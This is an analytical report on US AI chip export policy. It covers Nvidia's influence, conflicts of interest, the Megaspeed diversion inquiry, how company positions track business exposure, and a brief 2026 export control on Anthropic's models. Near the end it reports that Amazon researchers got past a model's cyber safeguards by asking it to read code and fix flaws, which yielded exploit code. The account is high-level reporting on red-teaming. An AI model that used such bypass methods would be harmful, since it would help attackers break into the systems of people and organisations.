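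The government also gave itself a financial interest in approving the sales, through the 15% payment of August 2025 and the later payment of 25% of the price of H200s. Trump said he had first asked for 20% in the August deal and that Huang had bargained him down. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, warned at the time that such an arrangement would encourage the government to grant licences.

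The Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application. The government avoids calling the 25% a licence fee by collecting it as a tariff, but the government still earns this money only when BIS approves a licence.

The financial incentive is smaller than it may seem. If Nvidia sold China the full $50 billion that Huang once hoped for, the government's 25% share would be $12.5 billion, less than 0.2% of annual federal spending. H200 sales have so far been very small. The money also goes to the Treasury, not to BIS or its staff. The revenue probably matters more as a political argument, because a president can present a controversial sale as a good deal for taxpayers.

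Warren said that Trump "apparently" still owned tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock and that Lutnick's family company "evidently" held some too. If she is right, both men have a conflict of interest, because they could profit from decisions that increase Nvidia's sales. That conflict would exist even if Nvidia had never lobbied them. To show capture, she would need evidence that the conflict affected their decisions.

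David Sacks has faced a similar charge. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser and a supporter of wider chip sales, had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. A spokeswoman for Sacks called the conflict-of-interest story false and said he had followed the government ethics rules that applied to him. The White House had also given him ethics waivers.

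Sacks's holdings in AI companies are a legitimate concern because he makes AI policy, but they don't clearly explain his support for selling chips to China. Most AI companies buy chips, so if the Institute for Progress is right that sales to China reduce the supply for American buyers, some of the companies he invested in would do better without those sales.

### Huang's resignation and return

Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026 after acknowledging a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips. He was back in his job 11 days later. The two are not related. American officials suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence, according to *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026). Others have been unable to confirm the suspicion, and China denies it.

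Huang says that he did not believe she was an agent and that the government never warned him about her. The important questions for chip policy are what the government knew about one of Nvidia's large customers and whether it told the company.

Trump then urged Nvidia to reinstate Huang. Vice President Vance also called the board to ask for Huang's return, according to Representative Ro Khanna, whose account Curi reported. Trump has acknowledged that he intervened partly because the stock market was falling.

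Nvidia's size can influence policy even without lobbying. Bad news about a company worth trillions of dollars can pull down the whole market, so a president has reason to protect it. Doing so is not necessarily capture, since a falling market hurts millions of people with savings. But concern about the market could also make a president reluctant to restrict Nvidia's sales even when security officials advise it.

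The strictest new rule in more than a year took effect on 19 November, while Huang was out of office. It limits Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres worldwide, and Nvidia's defenders can fairly cite it as evidence that the company had not captured the government. The scandal may have sped up the rule, but the rule is so detailed that BIS had probably been working on it for months.

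The rule is weaker evidence about the Commerce Department itself, because BIS credited the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had also blamed Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner, according to Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*. Other parts of the government may have pushed the Commerce Department to act. If so, the new rule would show that Nvidia did not control the whole administration, but Nvidia could still have had too much influence over the department that licenses its chips.

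### What Huang has said about diversion

Nvidia's statements about smuggling matter because regulators rely on companies for information. If the government had loosened the controls because Nvidia wrongly assured it that no chips were being smuggled, that would be evidence of undue influence. Huang used to sound certain that smugglers weren't taking Nvidia's chips to China, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. In May 2025 he told reporters there was no evidence of diversion. Warren also quoted him as saying that he had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips.

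He said something different in December 2026. The table shows his written statements alongside his answers to senators, as Mollman quoted them, and Meeks's account of the House interview.

| Date | Setting | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December | Huang's written statement to the House | "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge" |
| 1 December | House interview, as described by Meeks | "he now agrees that some NVIDIA chips had been diverted to China" |
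| 3 December | Huang's written statement to the Senate | "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China" |
| 3 December | Huang's answer to Scott | "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" |
| 3 December | Huang's answer to Warren | "It is my belief that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China" |

Huang no longer denies that smuggling occurred. He says it happens far down the supply chain, through "our customers' customers' customer". He also says Nvidia has found no proof against Megaspeed but is still investigating. In writing, he told the Senate that he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a buyer it suspected of passing them on to China.

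Those admissions do not mean that Nvidia smuggled chips or knowingly helped anyone who did. The Justice Department has opened a criminal investigation into possible violations involving Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. The department subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, according to *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Hanson noticed that Huang's written statement to the Senate on Thursday was narrower than his statement to the House on Tuesday. He told the House what Megaspeed had done, but wrote to the Senate only about what he had believed, which could remain true even if investigators proved diversion. The Senate statement also omitted his earlier statement that he believed Nvidia had complied with all the relevant laws, although he told the senators in person that it had.

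He also seems to have recalled more at the second appearance. House Republicans said he could not recall or did not know why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Two days later he told the Senate that Nvidia's inspectors had the impression that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", and that Teter had then put the company on a no-sale list. Teter had testified to the House in between. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the two men's accounts did not match and that he believed Teter more.

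Warren told Huang "there is no way that you didn't know that" the chips were going to China (Boniello, *‘You Are Under Oath!' Warren Warns Huang Repeatedly in Heated Exchange*, 2026). After the hearing, she said he had "demonstrably lied to Congress" and that she would ask other committee members about referring him to the Justice Department for perjury (Inquisitr, *Warren to begin seeking criminal referral of Jensen Huang for alleged perjury*, 2026). A referral would only ask prosecutors to consider the case. To convict him, they would have to prove that he did not believe what he said, which is difficult when so many of his statements are about his own beliefs.

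Huang's claim that Nvidia followed the law addresses Scott's questions about evasion but not Warren's charge about policy, because a company could persuade the government to loosen a rule and then obey the looser rule.

### Whether the Commerce Department held back

The Commerce Department's handling of Megaspeed comes closest to showing capture. Whether the H200 approval was capture depends on whether the sales were good for the US, and experts disagree about that. Smuggling is easier to judge because even Nvidia calls it unacceptable. If officials ignored it to protect Nvidia's sales, they put the company's interests ahead of the public's.

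Gioino reports that in May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June. The department blacklisted seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, three of them with Megaspeed in their names, but only after more than a year. In the meantime the administration allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200 to China. It approved very large sales to Chinese companies, according to documents described in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026).

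Warren said that Lutnick's Commerce Department had "reportedly muzzled investigators" who were looking into Megaspeed. *TIMELINE*, by the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, also accuses the department of mishandling the affair. If officials silenced investigators to protect Nvidia, that would almost certainly be regulatory capture.

There are less damaging explanations for the delay. Investigators may wait to blacklist a company to avoid alerting it, and BIS may have had too few staff. Anthropic was already asking for more enforcement funding in April 2025. Commerce officials may also have been slow or careless for reasons unrelated to Nvidia.

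The history also partly supports Nvidia. The company says it never received an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell an exporter that it needs a licence to ship to a particular customer. Nvidia cut Megaspeed off without one, well before the government blacklisted Megaspeed. This makes it less likely that Nvidia was using its influence to protect Megaspeed in particular, but officials may still have avoided a scandal because they wanted Nvidia's sales to China to continue.

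Meeks has asked why the administration didn't tell Nvidia about its concerns and why it did not "carefully vet and reject H200 license applications". He assumes that the government failed to warn Nvidia and that it was too generous to the company. Both could be true if the investigators and the officials who approved sales weren't sharing information.

Scott has ordered Lutnick to preserve the department's records on Nvidia and Megaspeed and has asked for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025. Those records may show what officials knew about diversion when they approved the sales, and whether anyone stopped an investigation after hearing from Nvidia. Senators want Lutnick to answer questions in person at a hearing on 17 December.

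## Do companies' positions match their business exposure?

Government records may show how Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department, but they can't show whether Jensen Huang or Dario Amodei believes his own argument. Comparing many companies gives some indirect evidence, because an outsider can work out what a company stands to gain or lose without knowing what its executives think.

### When a stance reveals a motive

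Nvidia would argue for selling chips to China whether it cared only about money or its CEO, Jensen Huang, sincerely thought the sales made the US safer. Its stance therefore doesn't show which explanation is right. Anthropic's support for controls is equally uninformative about its motives.

A likelihood ratio makes this exact. It is the probability of what a company did if self-interest decides its stance, divided by the probability of the same thing if conviction does. An observer multiplies their starting odds that self-interest, rather than conviction, decides the stance by this ratio to get the new odds. The hypothetical cases below start from even odds and treat a company's stated beliefs as its convictions.

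| What the company does | Probability if self-interest decides | Probability if conviction decides | Likelihood ratio | New odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports a policy that suits both its profits and its stated beliefs | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | Even |
| Supports a policy that suits its beliefs but costs it money | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1/9 | 9 to 1 for conviction |
| Opposes a policy that suits its beliefs but costs it money | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 9 to 1 for self-interest |

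A company's position is evidence of its motive only when its beliefs and its profits favor different policies. This is rare, since few companies announce beliefs that would cost them money.

The positions of a whole industry can be informative even when no single company's position is. If companies' views on security had nothing to do with their business, they would take the profitable side about half the time. Suppose self-interest would lead them to take it 90% of the time. Each company on the profitable side then multiplies the odds in favour of self-interest by 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8, and if all eight of eight companies were on that side, the odds would be multiplied by about 110. The true figure would be lower, because companies that trade with and invest in one another don't decide independently.

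Even a perfect match between companies' positions and their business exposure would not prove that anyone was lying, because executives may come to believe what helps their company. People may also start or join companies that suit beliefs they already hold.

### What companies earn in China

The simplest measure of exposure is the share of a company's revenue that comes from China. The figures below are from Nvidia's annual reports and combine mainland China and Hong Kong. Nvidia's fiscal years end in January, so fiscal 2022 ended about eight months before the first of the current controls.

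| Nvidia's fiscal year | Revenue from China ($ billion) | Share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7.1 | 26% |
| 2023 | 5.8 | 21% |
| 2024 | 10.3 | 17% |
| 2025 | 17.1 | 13% |

Huang said in February 2025 that Nvidia's China revenue was half what it had been before the restrictions, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft urges Trump administration to relax chip export curbs* (2025). China's share of Nvidia's revenue did halve, but revenue from China in dollars more than doubled while sales elsewhere grew even faster. The figures include chips for video games as well as AI. They also count sales by billing location, so they miss any chips that a company in Singapore bought and passed on to China.

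Nvidia has since told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling licensed H200s there. Faisal reports that the company still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in its latest quarter.

Other companies have depended on China more heavily. In their 2024 fiscal years, AMD drew 24% of its revenue from China, ASML 36%, Applied Materials 37% and Lam Research 42%. Chinese factories were buying unusually large numbers of machines that year, partly because they feared new controls. ASML has told investors to expect China to account for about 20% of its revenue in 2026.

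The effect a rule change would have on a company's profits explains its position better than its share of revenue from China does. The toolmakers have the highest share, but they oppose the controls much less vocally than Nvidia. Nvidia now has little Chinese revenue to lose but could gain a market that Huang has valued at $50 billion. American AI labs sell almost nothing in China but can still profit from a control that raises their rivals' costs.

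### Predicted and actual positions

The table shows the stance each company's business exposure predicts and the stance it has taken. Later parts of the section give the evidence for the less familiar entries.

| Company | Main exposure | Predicted stance | Actual stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Lost chip sales in China | Fewer controls | Asks for more sales |
| AMD | Lost chip sales in China | Fewer controls | Accepts some controls, asks for simpler and looser ones |
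| Applied Materials, Lam Research | Orders lost to foreign toolmakers | Fewer controls, or equal ones for rivals | Ask that allies' companies face the same limits |
| ASML | Sales and servicing in China | No extension of US controls to allies | Has questioned the security case for more controls |
| Micron | Chinese memory makers | Tighter controls on those makers | Reportedly pushes for them |
| Apple | High memory prices | Freedom to buy Chinese memory | Asks for it |
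| Microsoft | Competition for chips, data centres abroad | Tight rules for China, loose ones for its own sites | Asks for both |
| Amazon | The same, plus its own chips and a stake in Anthropic | The same | Privately backed priority for American buyers |
| Google | Its own chips, cloud and models, plus a stake in Anthropic | Tight rules for China | Took no position on that priority |
| Meta | Large chip purchases, advertising sold to Chinese companies | Unclear | Took no position |
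| Anthropic | Competition from Chinese labs | Tight rules for China | Asks for them |
| OpenAI | The same competition, heavy reliance on Nvidia | Unclear | Wants China kept out, doubts that chip controls work |

Most companies' positions match their business interests, and none of them campaigns for a policy that would clearly cost it a lot of money. This is fairly strong evidence that exposure shapes positions, but it is weaker than it looks, because anyone who draws up such a table already knows what the companies have said, which can influence how they judge each company's exposure. Meta's and OpenAI's exposure could explain almost any stance, so their positions aren't evidence either way.

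Academic research on company lobbying deals mostly with tariffs. MIT political scientist In Song Kim used federal disclosure reports to build a dataset of lobbying by all publicly traded American manufacturers. In *Political Cleavages within Industry* (2017), he found that productive exporting companies were more likely to lobby for lower tariffs, especially if customers couldn't easily switch to another company's product.

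That result fits Nvidia, a very successful exporter whose chips are hard to replace. It also suggests why companies in one industry often lobby separately, since a company with a distinctive product keeps most of the gain from a looser rule. But a tariff has no military purpose, so the companies Kim studied had fewer reasons besides profit to take a side.

### Toolmakers and the demand for equal limits

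American toolmakers complain that when the US restricts them alone, Chinese factories buy from ASML in the Netherlands or Tokyo Electron in Japan instead. The toolmakers ask the US government to get its allies to apply the same limits.

Trade figures partly support the complaint. China's imports of chipmaking machines reached a record $51.1 billion, almost five times as much as a decade earlier, according to the Internet Governance Project. The US share fell from 23% to 9% over that decade, although the value of imports from the US rose from roughly $2.4 billion to $4.6 billion. At the old share, they would have been nearly $12 billion.

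These figures exaggerate how much the American companies lost. Much of the growth came from Singapore, where Applied Materials has a large factory, and customs officials record a machine by where it was shipped from. Applied Materials drew 37% of its revenue from China in 2024, so it was clearly still selling a great deal there.

The MATCH Act would give American toolmakers much of what they want. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their controls with American ones, and the bill would restrict sales and servicing of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines. Faisal reports that negotiators softened the servicing terms, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of being banned from doing so.

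A toolmaker interested only in profit would prefer no controls, but if it had to face them, it would want its competitors to face the same ones. A security official would also want allies to join in, because a control does little if China can buy a similar machine elsewhere. The toolmakers' request for matching allied controls is therefore about equally likely whether they care about profit or security. They would reveal more about their motives by backing a control that cost them more than it cost their foreign rivals.

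In September 2024 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the American restrictions were getting harder to justify on national security grounds and looked more economically motivated. He may be right about some of the lobbying, but his company would lose business if people disagreed with him.

### Micron and its Chinese competitors

Micron, the only large American maker of memory chips, competes with two Chinese companies, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC). Both need foreign machines to expand. The Internet Governance Project cites a Reuters report that Micron is a driving force behind the MATCH Act, and gives "special interest lobbying" as the reason Congress wants tighter controls than the Trump administration does.

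Micron has a clear motive. It buys chipmaking machines but doesn't make them for sale, so a ban on selling them to its Chinese competitors costs it almost nothing directly. It also has less to fear from Beijing than it once did, because in 2023 China barred operators of important infrastructure from buying its chips. But Micron's interests can't explain all the activity in Congress, because the MATCH Act is one of several bills, and most of the others would do little or nothing for a memory maker.

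In July 2026 Micron was also trying to stop Apple from buying Chinese memory. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had asked President Trump and senior officials to let Apple use CXMT and YMTC chips in products sold outside the US, according to *Trump caught between Apple and Micron in fight over Chinese chips* (2026). Memory prices had quadrupled in a year. Apple argued that its plan would ease the shortage and might lower prices for Americans, and cited Micron's gross profit margin of more than 80% as evidence of price gouging.

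Micron's executives warned that Chinese suppliers could destroy the American memory industry, as China had helped destroy the American steel industry. They said a better way to address the shortage was for Micron to build American factories faster. The company plans to spend $250 billion in the US.

Each company took the side that served its financial interests. But there is a security case against Apple's plan whether or not Micron makes it, because the Pentagon lists both Chinese suppliers as military companies and YMTC is also on a trade blacklist. Apple and Micron both donated to the White House ballroom, so the donations can't explain why an official would favour one over the other.

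### What the GAIN AI Act would have required

The GAIN AI Act divided American technology companies more sharply than any other proposal on chips. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren put it forward in September 2025 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Under the text in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a company that wanted a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China or another country of concern would first have to:

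- publish the proposed sale, with its price and quantity, and give American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for the chips on the same terms;
- give preference to any American buyer that asked;
- certify that no American orders were waiting, and that the sale would not create a backlog or use up capacity needed for American buyers;
- certify that it was not offering foreign customers better prices or terms.

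The Commerce Department would have to deny any application without these certifications. The Act covered chips with memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, so it applied to the H20 despite that chip's modest processing power.

In November six senators introduced a revised version of the September text as a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). It no longer required chipmakers to publish prices, contract terms or the names of customers, and it applied only to chips for data centres. A new exemption let a "trusted United States person", in practice probably a large cloud company, send chips without the usual licence to any country that was not a country of concern, as long as it kept ownership and control of them.

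To qualify, a company would need strong physical and computer security and annual audits or attestations. It could not put most of its computing power outside the US, and owners based in countries of concern could hold no more than 10% of the company.

### Why Microsoft and Amazon supported it

The exemption closely resembles what Microsoft had requested. In February 2025 the company urged the administration to relax the AI Diffusion Rule's limits on chips for countries such as the United Arab Emirates, where Microsoft was developing data centres. In May its president, Brad Smith, asked senators to scrap those limits and allow exports to data centres run by trusted providers, according to a hearing summary by the Tiber Creek Group (2025), a Washington lobbying firm. In July he was still recommending a "trusted cloud", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Microsoft President Hopes US Builds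 on AI Chip Deal With UAE* (2025).

A lot of money depended on those rules. In written testimony published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Microsoft put its spending on data centres and other AI infrastructure at more than $80 billion for the fiscal year, with more than half of it in the US. That could leave almost $40 billion for other countries.

By mid-November Microsoft had publicly endorsed the Act, and officials at Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff that they supported it too. Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025) also listed Anthropic as a supporter. Microsoft and Amazon are among Nvidia's largest customers, so it was unusual for them to oppose the company.

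Supporters of the Act talked mainly about scarce chips, but the two cloud companies had recently pointed investors to other constraints. On 29 October Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company had been short of space or power in recent years rather than chips. A day later Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, said the bottleneck was perhaps power, though it might move to chips at some point. Both remarks appear in Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025). If they were accurate, priority access to Nvidia's chips was worth less to these companies than it seemed, and the exemption or weaker Chinese competition may have mattered more.

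None of this shows that Microsoft was insincere. Keeping chips out of China while letting trusted American companies build elsewhere is a consistent security policy, and Anthropic wants something similar.

Microsoft's response to a provision in the same defence bill limiting American investment in China is more revealing. The company tried to change the provision and appears to have won at least a temporary concession, according to the Washington Examiner's *Microsoft, politically connected, seeks to alter Chinese investment provision in defense bill*. A company guided only by fear of Chinese technology would presumably have welcomed the limits. Microsoft may have had reasonable objections to the wording, but it did not take a hard line on China in one of the few cases where doing so conflicted with profit.

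### Nvidia's objection and the question of scarcity

Nvidia said the GAIN AI Act was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist" and that selling the H20 did not affect its supply of other products. But in August 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had told investors that the H100 and H200 were sold out. Nvidia later said that chip sales were separate from cloud rentals, according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*.

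In a letter to senators, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) and American Compass argued that if Nvidia was right that there were enough chips for everyone, it could easily meet American demand and then sell to China, so the Act would cost it little.

Nvidia's opposition to the Act doesn't prove that chips were scarce, because a chipmaker could sincerely object to it even with plenty of chips. Brookings points out that a Chinese buyer would be less willing to offer a good price knowing that an American company could take the deal at the last minute. A chipmaker would also have to certify that it could not "reasonably foresee" a backlog over the following 12 months, and officials might judge that promise in hindsight.

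The Semiconductor Industry Association also opposed the Act, as did the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose 80 members include Microsoft and Amazon. In a September letter to congressional leaders, ITI (2025) called the Act "overly broad" and said that it would strain BIS and help Chinese chipmakers. ITI sent the letter before the exemption for trusted companies appeared in the Senate bill, and noted that it was giving its members' collective opinion, not the position of any one member.

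The same letter supported a $122 million budget increase for BIS, and Anthropic has also asked for more enforcement funding. Almost any company could support this without much harm to its business, so the support is very weak evidence of anyone's motives.

### Who stayed silent, and how the Act failed

Google and Meta took no position. One explanation for companies' silence is that they fear Nvidia. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer that Nvidia could move critics "to the back of the line" for chips.

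Fear of Nvidia doesn't explain the companies' positions very well. Google has less reason than most to fear Nvidia because it has its own AI chips, yet it said nothing, while Microsoft relied heavily on Nvidia and spoke publicly. Google may have cared less because, with its own chips, it would gain less from priority access to Nvidia's chips. Meta would have gained from priority access, but about 11% of its 2024 revenue came from advertisers in China, which gave it a reason not to provoke Beijing.

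Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reported that the Senate passed its defence bill, with the Act in it, by 77 votes to 20 in October 2025. The House version didn't include the Act. Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) reported that White House officials urged members of Congress in November to reject it. The negotiators left the Act out of the final text, and Trump signed the defence bill on 18 December, ten days after he announced the H200 sales.

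Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* called the outcome a massive lobbying win for Nvidia and a loss for Microsoft and Amazon. Some of the world's largest companies were on each side, so lobbying by large companies doesn't always succeed. The White House already favoured selling chips, which may have mattered more than anything the companies did.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

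Anthropic and OpenAI both develop frontier models, compete with Chinese labs and keep their products out of China. If competition alone decided their positions, they would say much the same about chip controls.

OpenAI and Anthropic agree that China should not get the best American technology. In a March 2025 filing on the government's AI Action Plan, OpenAI proposed putting China in a category of countries barred from American AI systems, while giving many other countries easier access. In an April filing on the AI Diffusion Rule, Anthropic also favoured easier access for countries that met security conditions.

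The companies disagree more about what controls can achieve. In May 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that the US should try to lead the spread of AI, with suitable guardrails, rather than stop it. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, accepted that security requires some controls, but she and Altman both supported rescinding the Diffusion Rule. That August, CNBC reported Altman telling reporters that his instinct was that chip controls don't work, because China could build its own factories or find other ways around them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, by contrast, has made support for chip controls one of his main public causes.

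Differences in supply could explain why OpenAI and Anthropic take different positions, even if they hold the same beliefs. OpenAI relies on Nvidia for most of its computing power and plans large data centres abroad, so it has reasons to avoid a quarrel with Nvidia and to want loose rules outside China. Anthropic can also buy chips from Google and Amazon.

The comparison still favours conviction a little. Suppose a lab in Anthropic's position would campaign openly for controls 50% of the time if it were self-interested, since other companies with similar interests kept quiet, and 90% of the time if it acted from conviction. Starting from even odds, Anthropic's campaigning then implies a 64% chance of conviction (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5)). If Anthropic's independence from Nvidia raises the 50% to 70%, the chance of conviction is only 56%. These numbers are guesses, but other reasonable guesses would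 also shift the odds only slightly.

In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and two months later Amodei compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. A company concerned only with money might have spoken more mildly about a new investor, though Nvidia would have found it awkward to withdraw over a speech.

Altman has expressed doubt that chip controls work, even though they hold back OpenAI's Chinese competitors. A lab that cared only about weakening those competitors would have little reason to say this, so his remark is some evidence that he meant it. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI did not depend so heavily on the chipmaker that wants the controls loosened.

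### Analysts and the people who fund them

Think tanks don't sell chips or models, but some of their donors do. The Brookings commentary against the GAIN AI Act discloses that Amazon and Microsoft are unrestricted donors to the institution. Both companies supported the Act, so their money is a poor explanation for Brookings's view. However, donors may not care much about a single article, and companies rarely withdraw general support over one.

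CSIS also published a commentary against the Act, *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers*. In it, Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer and consultant, argues that the Act was protectionist because it would ration even weaker chips that pose no threat to security. He quotes Michael Kratsios, who said in July 2025 that the US had more than enough chips for the next couple of years.

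Gregory Allen, who also works at CSIS, told Transformer that demand for Nvidia's chips has far exceeded supply since 2022, so every chip sold to China would have meant one fewer for another buyer. Donor influence can't easily explain why he and his colleague disagree on such a basic fact about the market.

Some supporters of the controls have financial links to Anthropic. The Institute for Progress has received grants from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Brad Carson, who signed the letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation, also helps lead Public First Action, a political group to which Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026. The gift came five months after the letter, so it can't have prompted the letter, but it makes Carson a less independent source now.

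On the other side, ITIF, which has defended sales of weaker chips, takes money from technology companies. Such links don't make an analyst wrong. AI labs and chipmakers would both naturally fund people who already agreed with them.

Comparing organisations' positions with their ideologies is another way to look for independent judgment. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) criticise Washington for protecting loopholes that China can exploit, even though AEI is a free-market think tank that might be expected to resist limits on trade. American Compass, which supported the GAIN AI Act, is also conservative but much more willing to see the government intervene in markets. AEI and American Compass reached similar conclusions about China from quite different views of economics.

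Much of the analysts' disagreement is about chips a step or more behind the best, such as the H20. Another Brookings commentary from 2025 favoured selling China highly capable chips, but not the most capable ones. Howell objects that the Act strays from the controls' original purpose, which he says was to keep the most advanced technology from China. Weaker chips are also the ones Nvidia has had the best chance of getting permission to sell.

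## Do positions change when the money changes?

Following one company over time is a better test of whether money explains its position than comparing companies at a single moment. A single comparison can't show whether the belief or the business interest came first. If a position starts to cost a company more money and the company keeps it anyway, money is a weaker explanation for it.

Anthropic faced an abrupt change of this kind on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department applied export controls to the company's two best models. Anthropic had long campaigned for export controls on chips.

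### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days earlier. Both used the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, had safeguards to stop people from using it to break into computer systems. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, which could use it to find flaws in their own software.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the US, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. That included citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude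 Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American export control on a particular frontier model.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. According to Axios' *Scoop* on the order, an official said the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. In *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) reported a second reason, the suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this in their talks about the order.

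Amazon reported a flaw in a product it profits from, both as one of Anthropic's largest investors and as a seller of access to its models. But a cloud company also has to protect its customers from hackers, so the report may not have been against Amazon's interests overall.

| Date (2026) | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | |
| 12 June | Receives the order and shuts both models off | |
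| 26 June | Gets permission to supply Mythos 5 to trusted partners | Offers GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request |
| 30 June | Announces that Commerce has lifted the controls | |
| 1 July | Restores access | |
| 9 July | | Date set for the public release of GPT-5.6 |

Lutnick wrote in a letter of 30 June that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days.

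No export control covered OpenAI's models, but two White House offices asked the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI gave the government the names of proposed customers and described the arrangement as voluntary. A White House official later insisted that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the end of the limits. The difference between a request and a requirement was probably smaller in practice than it sounds, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused.

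### What Anthropic objected to

Anthropic had asked for something similar to the order. Days earlier, Dario Amodei had published his proposal for outside testing and a government power to block releases. He wanted a new law, with testing before release. Commerce used an existing law after release and published no standard that a model had to meet. Graylin and Rosenwasser therefore overstate the similarity when they write, in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026), that the administration "invoked exactly that authority" against Anthropic.

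Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic objected to the evidence and the process. The letter gave no details of the security concern. As far as Anthropic could tell, the method was to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with such a weakness, no frontier lab could release anything. The company mentioned the order's wide scope, including its effect on foreign employees, but did not argue that allied countries should be exempt.

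Anthropic's own later tests supported its position on the evidence. In one case, Amazon's researchers had got Fable to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also says the government's testers agreed that Fable's safeguards were very strong.

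The administration gave a different account. David Sacks said Amodei had called the problem minor and refused to fix it. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quoted a senior official who said much the same. Anthropic then fixed it in under three weeks, with a new filter that it says blocks the method more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, which annoys customers. So Anthropic could have acted sooner at some commercial cost, but if weaker models gave hackers the same help, waiting did little harm.

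### Why Anthropic may have kept to the principle

Anthropic kept supporting a government power after officials used it on the company, and complained only about its misuse. When the controls ended, it asked for rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers". This is how a company guided by conviction would act, whereas one guided by self-interest might be expected to turn against the power.

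There are good commercial explanations for this too. Anthropic needed officials to relent, and it had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the share sale. Bove also mentions federal contracts, but Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, so the share sale was probably the more pressing reason.

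The order also gave Anthropic a new interest in general rules, because an improvised order can single out one lab and a law that applies equally would also bind OpenAI.

OpenAI's behaviour makes the commercial explanation more likely. It cooperated, said it did not want government clearance to become the "long-term default", and asked for a "repeatable process". If two labs under similar pressure respond similarly, Anthropic's history of asking for regulation may have had little to do with its response.

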